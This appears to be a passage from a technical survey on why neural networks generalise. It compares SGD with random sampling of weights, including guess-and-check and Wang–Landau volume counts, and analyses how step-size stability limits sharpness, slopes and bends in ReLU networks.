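The Hessian describes the loss at one point, but a low-loss region can extend well beyond the range where that description holds. The same function may also appear in many separate regions, and its volume is the sum of theirs, so it can be large even if each minimum is sharp. Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling can make a low-loss region infinitely large, so studies of volume usually restrict the weights to a bounded range or measure each region by its probability under the distribution of starting values.

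### SGD as a random sampler

To compare training with random sampling, Mingard and colleagues defined a function as the labels a network predicts for the test examples. For each experiment, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks on two-class tasks from random starting points and counted how often each function appeared. They estimated the posterior separately with Gaussian processes, probabilistic models that match randomly drawn networks in the limit of infinite width.

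The probabilities from random sampling and from training agreed closely across several architectures, on digits, clothing images and film reviews. Posterior probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and both methods mostly produced functions from a tiny fraction with low error. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD is not the main source of the bias towards good solutions. Adam, RMSProp and other optimisers gave slightly different distributions, which they treated as a second-order effect.

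This evidence has two weaknesses. The Gaussian process is only an approximation for networks of finite width. Also, in most experiments training stopped at the first epoch with zero training error, so any preference that gradient descent shows later, as it continues to lower the loss, would not appear in the counts.

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* also found that the choice of optimiser matters less than the shape of the loss. It reports that an image network generalised far better than a linear model with all 13 training methods tested, 2 of which do not follow the gradient. However, a linear model is easy to beat, and results still differed between the methods.

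Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues tested whether networks need the noise from small batches to generalise in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021). They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every batch and reached 95.68 per cent accuracy, comparable to a strong SGD baseline. Accuracy still exceeded 95 per cent without random augmentation, when no randomness entered the updates.

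Ordinary full-batch training did not achieve this. Geiping and colleagues needed more steps, limits on the size of the gradient and an explicit penalty. Earlier analyses had shown that SGD with step size η behaves approximately as if it were minimising

L(w) + (η/4K) Σ ‖∇L_b(w)‖²

where the sum runs over K batches and L_b is the loss on batch b. Suppose that two examples have gradients of 1 and −1 for some weight. The full gradient is zero, but with batches of one the penalty is η/4, so small batches favour settings where the examples do not conflict. Adding a penalty of this kind to full-batch training can reproduce the effect without noise. The experiment shows that gradient noise is unnecessary, but it leaves open whether the optimiser's bias is, because Geiping and colleagues still used gradient descent and replaced part of SGD's implicit bias with an explicit one.

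### Guess and check

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues trained networks without gradients. One of their methods, guess and check, is the random procedure described at the start of this section. Chiang and colleagues found that, with very small training sets, such methods reached test accuracy comparable to that of SGD. They concluded that implicit regularisation is generic and does not depend strongly on the optimiser.

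The training sets have to be small because the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of examples. If there are two classes and a random network has an independent 50% chance of classifying each example correctly, it fits 16 examples about once in 65,536 attempts and 32 examples about once in 4.3 billion. With ten equally likely classes, fitting 30 examples would take about 10³⁰ attempts.

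Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the agreement between SGD and guess and check to SGD's starting weights. They repeated the experiment with 2,000 small convolutional networks and 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When the starting weights were uniform between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, average test accuracy was 83.6 per cent for SGD and 82.8 per cent for guess and check. With standard starting weights, which depend on the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3 per cent.

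Large starting weights produce large class scores. Once a network classifies an example correctly by a score difference of 20, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to that difference is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, compared with 0.27 for a difference of 1. With large starting weights, SGD therefore practically stops as soon as it has fitted the data. The scale of the weights does not affect guess and check in this way, because multiplying all the weights in a ReLU layer by a positive constant leaves the predicted class unchanged.

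Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. Although these networks already fitted every training example, SGD improved their test accuracy in almost all cases and brought them to the level of networks trained in the ordinary way. Functions that generalise this well must therefore occupy a small share of the volume that fits 16 examples, but gradient descent still finds them.

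Part of the difference may arise because guess and check stops at zero training errors, while SGD goes on to increase the margin, the distance between the training examples and the decision boundary. Peleg and Hein examined networks that SGD had trained for only one epoch, whose margins were similar to those of the random networks. At equal values of a margin-based loss, the SGD networks were still more accurate than the random ones.

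The two studies also differ on network width. Chiang and colleagues compared networks at equal loss, after dividing the class scores by the product of the layers' weight norms, and reported that random networks generalise better as they become wider. Peleg and Hein argue that this normalisation is not comparable across widths. When they instead divided by how steeply the scores respond to the input, the trend reversed. In plain test accuracy, which avoids the choice of normalisation, random networks hardly changed with width, while networks trained with SGD improved.

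### Counting binary networks

Guess and check cannot test larger training sets, but a method from statistical physics can estimate volumes without relying on random guesses to fit the data. In physics, the logarithm of such a volume is an entropy. Ge Zhang applied the method to a small network that separated points on a spiral in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022). Among parameter settings with no training errors, those occupying the largest volume had very high test accuracy.

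Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this to several tasks and larger training sets in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. The version published in 2026 reports that, at low training loss, the states that fill most of the volume generally outperformed those reached by SGD, especially in narrower networks. Peleg and Hein found the opposite.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the size of the training set explained the conflict. They studied sets of 30, 300 and 600 examples from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with equal numbers from all ten classes. Every weight in their networks was either 1 or −1, so they could define volume as a count of weight settings. The base network had 75,958 weights and so about 10²²⁸⁶⁶ possible settings. A deeper version had 76,282 weights and a wider one 151,862.

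They wanted to know g(A, Q), the number of settings that classify A training examples and Q test examples correctly. The Wang–Landau algorithm estimates it with a random walk:

1. Set every estimate g(A, Q) to 1, every visit count to 0 and the update factor f to e, about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (here between three and nine) and compute the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio exceeds 1. Otherwise keep the old weights.
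4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair of accuracies by f and add 1 to its visit count.
5. When the visit counts are nearly equal, reset them to 0, replace f by its square root and continue.
6. Stop when f is close enough to 1. Here the natural logarithm of f had to fall from 1 to 2⁻¹⁷, which takes 17 reductions.

Suppose one pair of accuracies has nine times as many settings as another. While their estimates are equal, the walk spends about nine times as long at the first pair, so the first pair's estimate grows faster. Once it reaches nine times the second's, which is the correct ratio, the acceptance rule cancels the difference in the number of settings. The walk then visits both pairs equally often, and the visit counts become flat.

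Pakman and colleagues divided the range of accuracies into overlapping windows, ran a separate walk in each and let neighbouring walks exchange networks. They also restricted the range to at most five training errors and a band of test accuracies around the peak. The slowest run still took 645 hours.

The table gives test accuracies in per cent. "Random" is the most common accuracy among networks without training errors. Sampling these networks at random would almost always return one with an accuracy close to it. Gradient training used a version of Adam adapted to binary weights, with either the full training set or small batches at each step.

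| Examples | Network | MNIST: random | MNIST: full batch | MNIST: small batch | Fashion: random | Fashion: full batch | Fashion: small batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Base | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| 30 | Deeper | 29.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 |
| 30 | Wider | 30.9 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 33.4 | 61.2 | 59.0 |
| 300 | Base | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
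| 300 | Deeper | 70.5 | 78.8 | 77.0 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 67.6 |
| 300 | Wider | 68.7 | 84.1 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 76.9 |
| 600 | Base | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| 600 | Deeper | 72.9 | 85.5 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
| 600 | Wider | 77.1 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 68.1 | 79.6 | 79.8 |

The average advantage of full-batch training over random sampling fell from 26.8 percentage points with 30 examples to 13.6 with 300 and 10.7 with 600. The advantage of small-batch training fell from 23.2 to 10.2 and then 8.5. The gap narrowed in all 12 comparisons between 30 and 300 examples, but widened again in four between 300 and 600. Full-batch training beat small-batch training in 16 of the 18 settings, so gradient noise does not explain the advantage over random sampling here.

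Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. The accuracy gap between full-batch training and random sampling does shrink in percentage points as examples are added, but partly because both accuracies are approaching 100 per cent. On MNIST, the base network's error under random sampling was 1.7 times its error under full-batch training with 30 examples (71.5 against 41.3 per cent) and 2.2 times with 600 (25.0 against 11.5 per cent). This ratio rose for all three networks on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST, so by this measure the optimiser's advantage shrank only on Fashion-MNIST.

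Even with 600 examples, gradient training outperformed random sampling in every setting by at least 5.4 points. The experiment therefore did not reach the regime in which Yang and colleagues found random sampling better. The two studies also selected networks differently, one by low training loss and the other by zero training errors, which may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Pakman and colleagues add that binary networks of moderate size may not behave like ordinary ones.

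In modular arithmetic, large-volume states can perform better than trained ones. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares the long memorising phase of grokking to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast to reach its most stable arrangement. Gradient-based optimisers can similarly lower the loss so quickly that a network gets trapped in a solution that does not generalise. An experimental optimiser based on the Wang–Landau method found generalising solutions with large weights without the long memorising phase.

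Even networks that have grokked the task can differ from large-volume networks. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) made networks memorise new, noisy data, then tested them on the original problem. Networks sampled according to volume kept about 95 per cent accuracy, while those trained with AdamW fell to about 75 per cent. The sampled networks also had a higher effective rank, meaning their weight matrices made significant use of more directions.

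### Why the number of examples matters

Random sampling should improve with more data because bad networks become less likely to fit every training example. If this probability falls fast enough, good networks can be extremely rare and still make up most of the networks that fit. A network with a test error of 30 per cent classifies n independent training examples correctly with probability 0.7ⁿ, which is about 1 in 44,000 for 30 examples and 1 in 10⁹³ for 600. Suppose that the functions with almost no error fill only 10⁻⁵⁰ of the parameter space. With 30 examples, bad networks can easily outnumber good ones among those that fit all the data. With 600, networks with an error of 30 per cent or more make up, on average, at most about 10⁻⁴³ of those that fit.

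Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, turned this reasoning into a theorem for deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. Suppose that a small network, with w units in each of d layers, approximates the true function closely. Now draw a larger network, with W units in each of D layers, uniformly from all those that fit n training examples to a given precision. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which it misses the true value by more than that precision is at most of order

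wdWD / n

ignoring logarithmic factors. The large network has roughly W²D parameters, so the bound depends largely on the size of the simplest explanation.

The proof embeds the small network in the large one by having w units in each layer copy it. The remaining units receive almost no input from these copies and have strongly negative biases, so they always output zero. The weights leaving them can then take any value. With w = 10 and W = 1,000, this leaves 990,000 of the million weights between two layers free. The copied weights can also vary slightly without changing the function much. Madhow and Wang call these weight settings deep lifts, and their combined volume makes simple functions common. Earlier proofs allowed only discrete weight values, because exact copies of the small network have zero volume when weights are continuous.

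The guarantee requires a lot of data. For w = 10, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 10, wdWD is 200,000, so n must be well above that for the bound to be informative. Madhow and Wang also allow some wrong labels, which the network still has to fit. If a fixed fraction of labels is wrong, the bound levels off at around W times that fraction. For 1,000 units and 1 per cent wrong labels this is 10, which is no constraint because an error rate cannot exceed 1. They acknowledge that uniform sampling cannot be used in practice, but study it because it isolates the part of generalisation that does not depend on the optimiser.

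Gradient descent can still generalise better than random sampling. Theorems from 2025 prove this for matrix factorisation, where the task is to recover a matrix from partial information by writing it as a product of other matrices. The number of factors corresponds to a network's depth, and their inner dimension to its width. Random sampling generalises worse as the width grows, but better as the depth grows.

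Properties of random matrices suggest why. The entries of a product of two very wide random matrices are almost independent, so the known entries are of little use for predicting the missing ones. A product of many random matrices is dominated by a few directions, which makes the missing entries easier to predict if the target has a similarly simple structure.

The effects of network size on random sampling therefore depend on the problem:

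| Setting | Greater network width | Greater depth |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein, up to 32 examples | Little change | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues, binary networks | Better in five of six comparisons | Mixed |
| Matrix factorisation, theorems | Worse | Better |

Peleg and Hein found that depth did not help SGD either, and often hurt it, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful when more data are available.

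### Measuring the volume around a trained network

For larger networks, researchers can only estimate the volume around a particular solution. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) did this for Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. Their neighbourhood included all weights reachable in a straight line from the trained weights without changing the predicted probabilities by more than a small amount. They estimated that randomly drawn starting weights would land there with a probability of about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million.

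That is nearly 12 decimal digits per parameter, while an ordinary 32-bit number holds fewer than ten, so storing the weights would take less information than the estimate implies. One reason the estimate is so high is that the method tends to underestimate volume. It measures how far the neighbourhood extends in random directions and raises each distance to the power of the number of parameters. Almost all the volume therefore comes from the rare directions in which the neighbourhood extends furthest, and a sample usually misses them. Scherlis and Belrose reduced the problem by sampling flatter directions more often, but they do not know how close their estimates are to the true value. Trained weights may also lie far from typical starting values, which would lower the probability of drawing them at random.

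The volume hypothesis concerns the relative volumes of different solutions, so such a tiny probability is not evidence against it. Scherlis and Belrose compared an image network trained normally with one trained using an extra loss term that rewarded mistakes on a separate "poison" set. The poisoned network fitted its training data but generalised worse, and it ended with the smaller volume. Its volume had been larger for much of training, but fell below the normal network's at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to overfit. Volume also shrank as Pythia learned, so a large volume can mean that a network has not learned much. Scherlis and Belrose's measure resembles the local learning coefficient, which describes how fast volume shrinks as the allowed loss approaches its minimum.

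Fan and colleagues used a similar method to ask why training on a small data set never finds the solutions that a large one would produce. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them. It classified 97.7 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 67.5 per cent for a network trained on 60 images. Under the loss on those 60 images alone, the minimum found with the full data set had a much smaller volume than the one found with 60 images. Peleg and Hein had seen something similar. Their narrowest network generalised well after training on 400 examples, but SGD did not find such weights when training on the smallest sets.

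When data is added, the solution found with 60 images no longer fits and its volume shrinks sharply, while the better solution keeps enough volume to become the largest. In image classification, the solution that training found always had a larger volume than those found with more data. The greatest distance the weights could move from the solution fell as a power of the number of examples. For a simple network on MNIST, the exponent was −0.18, so ten times as much data shortened this distance by about a third.

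In modular arithmetic and in a task with points on a spiral, the pattern broke down for larger training sets, and training sometimes found solutions with less volume than the alternatives. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be many such solutions, with a large combined volume. That is possible, but without an estimate of their number, the volume hypothesis is compatible with either result. Every measurement of volume around a single network has the same limitation.

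### Volume or simplicity

Pakman and colleagues make the more basic objection that it is close to a tautology to say networks generalise because generalising solutions fill most of the space. If most solutions generalise well, a random draw probably will too. The training set alone also cannot determine which solutions generalise, because that depends on the data the network is given later. They regard simplicity bias as the real explanation and large volume as one of its consequences.

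If we assign random labels to both the training and the test images, the volume of parameter space that the architecture gives to each function does not change, but hardly any of the volume that fits the training labels also fits the test labels. Generalising solutions occupy a large volume only when the architecture's bias towards simple functions matches the data. Neither the volume hypothesis nor simplicity bias explains why real data should be simple in the required sense.

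The objection does not affect the claim that optimisers reach solutions with probability roughly proportional to their volume. That claim could be false even if architectures strongly favour simple functions. The counts by Mingard and colleagues support it as an approximation, but the 96.3 per cent accuracy that Peleg and Hein obtained with SGD contradicts it for very small training sets.

Scherlis and Belrose doubt that training samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior. Within a valley of the loss, gradient descent settles much faster along steep directions than along flat ones, so it does not sample the low-loss parameter settings evenly. They find it more plausible that the probability of training ending in a region is proportional to the region's volume. They also suggest that adaptive methods such as Adam partly undo the architecture's bias towards simple functions, which might explain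 why these methods sometimes generalise worse than SGD. As a direct test, they propose measuring the volume of starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour, because this is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces it.

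## Large step sizes and the functions they rule out

Unlike random sampling, gradient descent cannot return every setting of the weights that fits the training data, because its step size makes some exact fits unstable. This instability is the simplest reason for an optimiser to end at wide minima, and in some networks it also restricts the functions that training can find.

### The stability limit

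The limit of 2/η on the largest Hessian eigenvalue follows from the loss being approximately quadratic near a minimum. At a distance δ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the gradient is λδ, so one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which for a positive λ means λ < 2/η. The largest eigenvalue must meet this condition because growth along a single eigenvector is enough to drive the weights away from the minimum. With η = 0.1, an eigenvalue of 15 gives a factor of −0.5, so each step overshoots the minimum but halves the distance to it. An eigenvalue of 25 gives a factor of −1.5, so each overshoot is larger than the last.

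*The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) credits this condition to Wu and colleagues (2018) and notes that the limit does not depend on the size of the network or training set. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability* (Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, 2021) proves that the limit also applies to SGD. With randomly drawn batches, SGD's average step equals a gradient descent step, so if the average displacement from the minimum grows, the average distance grows too. But staying below the limit does not guarantee that SGD is stable, because batch noise can drive the weights away from a minimum where gradient descent would settle.

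The condition puts a ceiling on sharpness, but it does not favour the widest minimum over others below the ceiling.

### The edge of stability

Gradient descent often trains right at this ceiling. Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2026), in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, describe the pattern that Cohen and colleagues documented in 2021. When every batch contains the full training set, training begins with progressive sharpening, in which sharpness rises until the largest eigenvalue passes 2/η. In the second phase, called the edge of stability, the eigenvalue hovers slightly above 2/η while the loss fluctuates but falls over time.

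The quadratic approximation predicts that the weights should fly apart at this point. They do not, and Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, trace the explanation to the next term in the expansion of the loss. Let S be the largest eigenvalue and u its eigenvector, and suppose that the weights swing back and forth along u around a slowly moving centre w. At a displacement x from the centre, the gradient is approximately

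∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w)

Over a full swing the middle term cancels, because x is positive half of the time and negative the other half. The last term does not cancel, because x² is never negative. If σ² is the average of x², the centre moves in the direction

−∇L(w) − ½σ²∇S(w)

so the oscillation acts as a penalty on sharpness. When S is above 2/η, the swings grow, the penalty strengthens and S falls. When S is below 2/η, the swings die out and S can rise again.

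*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes the path of the centre with a differential equation called the central flow. At the edge of stability, σ² takes the value that keeps S at 2/η. If following the loss gradient alone would raise S at a rate r = −∇L · ∇S, that value is σ² = 2r/‖∇S‖². The central flow therefore reduces the loss without increasing sharpness further.

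We can see the penalty at work in the two-weight network a · relu(wx), fitted to y = 1 at x = 1, whose sharpness at an exact fit is a² + w². If the current error is e = aw − 1, one step changes a to a − ηew and w to w − ηea. Squaring and subtracting gives

new a² − new w² = (1 − η²e²)(a² − w²)

With infinitely small steps, a² − w² would never change. With η = 0.5 and an error of 0.4, this difference shrinks by 4 per cent per step, whether the error is positive or negative. The exact fit at a = 0.4, w = 2.5 has a sharpness of 6.41, above the limit of 4, so the error cannot shrink to zero there. As long as moderate errors continue, the two weights become more equal in size, which moves the network towards flatter exact fits.

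### Gradient noise and label noise

Keskar and colleagues attribute the flatter minima of small-batch training to gradient noise. Huang and Deng add that this noise is stronger along steeper directions, which makes sharp minima especially hard to stay in.

In addition, SGD with small steps behaves as if its objective included η/4 times the average squared gradient of a batch, the penalty that Geiping and colleagues imitated in full-batch training. At an exact fit every example has a gradient of zero, so the penalty cannot distinguish one exact fit from another. It can do so if the labels contain noise that the network does not fit. For a network with one output and squared error, the gradient on an example is the remaining error times the gradient of the output. If the errors are independent noise with variance s², then for batches of one

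average squared gradient = s² × average ‖∇f‖² = s² × trace of the Hessian

so the penalty favours the flattest solutions.

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, show that this effect can reverse when a network has several outputs. Take a two-layer linear network that copies two independent inputs of variance 1 to two outputs. The weights a₁ and a₂ carry the inputs to two hidden units, b₁ and b₂ carry the results to the outputs, and all other weights are zero. The copy is exact when a₁b₁ = a₂b₂ = 1. If the label noise has a standard deviation of 1 on the first output and 7 on the second, then for batches of one

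average squared gradient = 50(a₁² + a₂²) + 2(b₁² + 49b₂²)

trace of the Hessian = 2(a₁² + a₂² + b₁² + b₂²)

The trace is lowest, at 8, when all four weights are 1, and the average squared gradient is then 200. The average squared gradient is lowest, at 160, when b₁² = 5 and b₂² = 5/7, and the trace is then 14.6. SGD therefore tends towards a sharper solution, in which a smaller b₂ passes less of the noise on the second output back to the first layer.

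For linear networks of any depth, Xu and colleagues proved that the solutions minimising this penalty all have the same sharpness, regardless of where training starts. They are the flattest exact solutions only if the noise is equal and independent across outputs. Otherwise, their sharpness grows at least as fast as the square root of the ratio of the largest noise variance to the smallest, and at most in proportion to that ratio. More uneven noise also led to sharper solutions in experiments with ordinary, recurrent and transformer networks. When the researchers switched a linear network to full-batch training partway through, the sharpening stopped, which confirms that batch noise caused it.

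They suggest that the effect could contribute to sharpening in language models, since words such as "the" are much easier to predict than most nouns. They did not test this on language data with naturally uneven noise. Their theory assumes small steps and fairly stable training, so it does not describe the edge of stability. A large step size might suppress the preference for sharp solutions.

### From a limit on weights to a limit on slopes

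The stability limit applies to the Hessian, and Dinh and colleagues showed that the Hessian can differ between weight settings that express the same function. The limit rules out a function if every weight setting that expresses it is too sharp.

The simplest case is the linear network f(x) = a · w · x, trained to output c at x = 1 with half the squared error as its loss. Every exact fit has aw = c and gives the same function, a line of slope c. As in the two-weight ReLU network, the sharpness at these fits is a² + w². Because (|a| − |w|)² cannot be negative,

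a² + w² ≥ 2|aw| = 2|c|

Rescaling the two weights therefore cannot bring the sharpness below 2|c|. Stability requires 2|c| ≤ 2/η, so gradient descent can remain stable only at slopes of magnitude up to 1/η, which is 2 when η = 0.5.

Suppose the target is 2.1, just above this limit, and a and w are equal. When the slope is 1.6, the error is −0.5, and the next step multiplies both weights by 1.25, which raises the slope to 2.5. The error is now 0.4, so the following step multiplies both weights by 0.8 and returns the slope to 1.6. Nearby starting points approach the same cycle, and training never fits the example.

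The step size here determines whether gradient descent can fit the data, but it does not favour one fitting function over another. Mulayoff and colleagues point out that this is true of deep linear networks generally, because different functions can have equally sharp minima. For instance, suppose f(x) = a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) fits the answer 10 at the input (1, 3). The sharpness is 100/a² + 10a², which depends only on a. Its lowest value is 63.2 whether the combined weights (aw₁, aw₂) are (1, 3) or (2.5, 2.5). Gradient descent and sign descent reached these two solutions in the first section's example.

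### A limit on bends

In ReLU networks, stability can also favour some exact fits over others. Mulayoff and colleagues studied networks with one input, one hidden layer and squared error. Such a network computes straight segments joined at knots, where hidden units switch on or off. Its second derivative f″ is zero along each segment and is concentrated at the knots, so the integral of |f″| is the sum of the changes in slope. If a network fits its training data exactly and SGD with step size η is stable there, then

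∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½

The weight g(x) depends on the training inputs. Let X be one of them, picked at random. Then g(x) is the smaller of

P(X > x)² · E[X − x | X > x] · √(1 + E[X | X > x]²)

and the corresponding expression for the inputs below x. Outside the range of the data, g is zero.

The proof follows the same pattern as the slope example. At an exact fit, the Hessian is the average over the training examples of ∇f∇fᵀ. A hidden unit adds to the curvature through both its incoming and its outgoing weights, and the inequality α² + β² ≥ 2|αβ| bounds their combined effect by their product. That product is the change in slope at the unit's knot, which rescaling leaves unchanged. Adding up the units shows that the largest eigenvalue is at least

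1 + 2 ∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx

for every way of expressing f with this architecture. The 1 comes from the constant added to the network's output. Stability requires the eigenvalue to be at most 2/η, which gives the bound.

For training inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, g is about 0.14 at x = 0 and 0.0013 at x = 0.8. With η = 0.5, the right-hand side of the bound is 1.5. A function with a single knot can therefore change slope by at most about 10.7 if the knot is at 0, and by at most about 1,100 if it is at 0.8. The limit is looser at 0.8 because a unit that switches on there is active for only a tenth of the inputs, and its output is small on most of those. Its weights hardly affect the training loss, so they add little curvature even if they create a sharp bend. The bound does not limit bends beyond the last training input, so it does not constrain how the network extrapolates.

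Mulayoff and colleagues trained a network with 80 hidden units on ten random points, using 183 step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.5 and the same starting weights each time. Larger steps gave smoother functions, especially near the centre of the data. With a large step size, the function was nearly flat in the centre but still bent sharply outside the data. In another run, they tripled the step size when the loss fell below 0.1. The loss jumped, and training ended at a different, smoother exact fit.

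The theorem assumes that no knot coincides with a training point, although very smooth exact fits tend to have knots there. A second theorem allows knots at training points but gives a looser bound.

### What smoothness guarantees with one input

A limit on bending does not by itself mean that a network predicts well. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, made the connection for noisy labels, where an exact fit would reproduce the noise. They first extended the bound to solutions that do not fit exactly. For inputs between −m and m, with m at least 1, it becomes

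∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½ + m√(2L)

where L is the training loss.

They then showed that stable solutions cannot fit pure noise unless the step size is very small. Suppose n inputs are evenly spaced over a fixed interval and their labels are independent noise with standard deviation σ. Neighbouring labels differ by about σ over a distance of order 1/n, so a function that passes through all of them has slopes of order σn. Its slope also has to change at the majority of the n points, so its total bending is of order σn². Gradient descent can settle at such a function only if the step size is of order 1/n² or smaller, however many hidden units the network has, so doubling the number of examples cuts the largest suitable step size to about a quarter.

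Away from the edges of the data, the difference between training and test error shrinks to zero for all stable solutions as the number of training examples, n, grows. If the network also fits the training data at least as well as the true function does, its mean squared distance from the true function is at most of order n^(−4/5), ignoring logarithmic factors. Ten times as much data reduces this bound by a factor of about 6. No method could do much better in the worst case over functions with limited total bending, and the error of kernel methods, which combine fixed features, provably shrinks more slowly.

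Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find a solution that fits this well, though it did in Qiao and colleagues' experiments over a wide range of step sizes. As the step size increases, test error first falls and then rises, because no stable solution can approximate the true function well if that function bends more than the limit allows.

### Why many inputs weaken the guarantee

Flatness also restricts networks with many inputs. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, use the fact that the first layer multiplies its weights W by the input x. Let v be the derivative of the network's output with respect to Wx. The derivative with respect to the weights then has size ‖v‖‖x‖, and the derivative with respect to the input has size at most ‖W‖‖v‖. If the output is insensitive to the first layer's weights, it must also change slowly with the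 input, unless W is large compared with x. This argument applies at the training inputs and constrains the function less far from them. Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, extended the analysis of bending to networks that have many inputs and fit the training data exactly.

In *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied what this smoothness guarantees when the labels are noisy. They took inputs spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. Each hidden unit now switches on when the input crosses a plane. If the plane is at distance t from the centre, the weight that replaces g is of order (1 − t)^(d+2). For t = 0.9 this is 0.001 in one dimension and 10⁻¹² in ten, so stability hardly restricts units that switch on near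 the surface of the ball.

In many dimensions, most of the ball's volume lies near its surface, which has room for exponentially many separate caps. A hidden unit can respond to a few training points in one cap and ignore the rest, so it can have large weights without adding much curvature. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering. It resembles the flat memorising network that Wen and colleagues constructed, in which each hidden unit responded to a single training example.

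The difference between training and test error still shrinks to zero as n grows, but very slowly. In the worst case it falls no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), and Liang and colleagues prove an upper bound of n^(−1/(2d+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten inputs, halving the difference takes at least 45 times as much data in the worst case, and halving the proven bound takes about 4 million times as much. For networks with small weights, such as those weight decay favours, the rate is n^(−1/4) whatever the number of inputs, so 16 times as much data is enough.

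They trained networks with up to five inputs on 32 to 512 examples of a linear target with noise of variance 1. Extra data helped less as the number of inputs grew. With five inputs and no weight decay, the error fell roughly as n^(−0.1), where n is the number of examples, so ten times as much data reduced it by only about a fifth. With weight decay, it fell faster than n^(−0.5).

They also trained networks with 2,048 hidden units on 512 examples with ten inputs. With a step size of 0.9, the units were active on at most about 10 per cent of the data but kept large weights, and the mean squared error was 1.105. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay, all units stayed active and the error was 0.055. The paper describes both figures as training errors, but they support its conclusion about overfitting only if they measure the distance from the true function. In that case, an error close to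 the noise variance means that the network has largely fitted the noise. The runs differ in both step size and weight decay, so they do not show how much each contributed.

The theory covers only networks with one hidden layer and inputs spread evenly over a ball. Real images and text have more structure, which would change the weight function and might allow less shattering.

### Small sharpness or small norm

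Without weight decay, small steps can also favour small weights. Matveev and colleagues found that increasing the step size lowers the sharpness of the final network but makes its weights larger. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on the first 5,000 images of MNIST or CIFAR-10, using all the images at every step, and stopped each run at the same training loss. They also varied the loss function, the activation function and the starting weights, and tested convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

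In all of these settings, the results changed at a critical step size of about 2/s, where s is the highest sharpness that training with infinitely small steps reaches on the way to the target loss. If s is 100, the critical step size is about 0.02. Below it, the final sharpness and the size of the weights hardly depend on the step size, because the path never reaches the stability limit. Above it, the final sharpness closely follows 2/η, while the weights grow. Matveev and colleagues found this whether they measured the weights by their absolute values, their squares or the singular values of the weight matrices. Mulayoff and colleagues had also seen such a threshold in their one-input networks when the starting weights were of moderate size.

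A small model shows why the two goals can conflict. Matveev and colleagues analysed linear models in which each weight is the square of a trained parameter, fitted to a single example. With two inputs the model is

f(x) = w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂

Suppose the true rule is x₁ + x₂ and the training example is (1, 3) with the answer 4. Exact fits satisfy w₁² + 3w₂² = 4. Their squared norm is w₁² + w₂² and their sharpness is 4(w₁² + 9w₂²). Relying more on the larger input allows smaller weights, but it also makes the fit sharper because the output is more sensitive to that input's weight.

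The table gives the exact fit with the smallest norm that each step size allows. The last column is the squared distance of (w₁², w₂²) from the true weights (1, 1), which equals the mean squared error on new inputs if their entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Step size | Sharpness limit | w₁², w₂² | Squared norm | Sharpness | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 50 | 0, 1.33 | 1.33 | 48 | 1.11 |
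| 0.05 | 40 | 1, 1 | 2 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 25 | 2.875, 0.375 | 3.25 | 25 | 3.91 |
| 0.125 | 16 | 4, 0 | 4 | 16 | 10 |

Neither the smallest-norm fit nor the flattest fit is best here, but that depends on the true rule. If the rule used only the second input, with a weight of 4/3, the smallest-norm fit would be exactly right. The table is also idealised, because gradient descent can diverge at step sizes for which a stable exact fit exists. Matveev and colleagues suggest that this may be why large step sizes do not always increase test error in practice.

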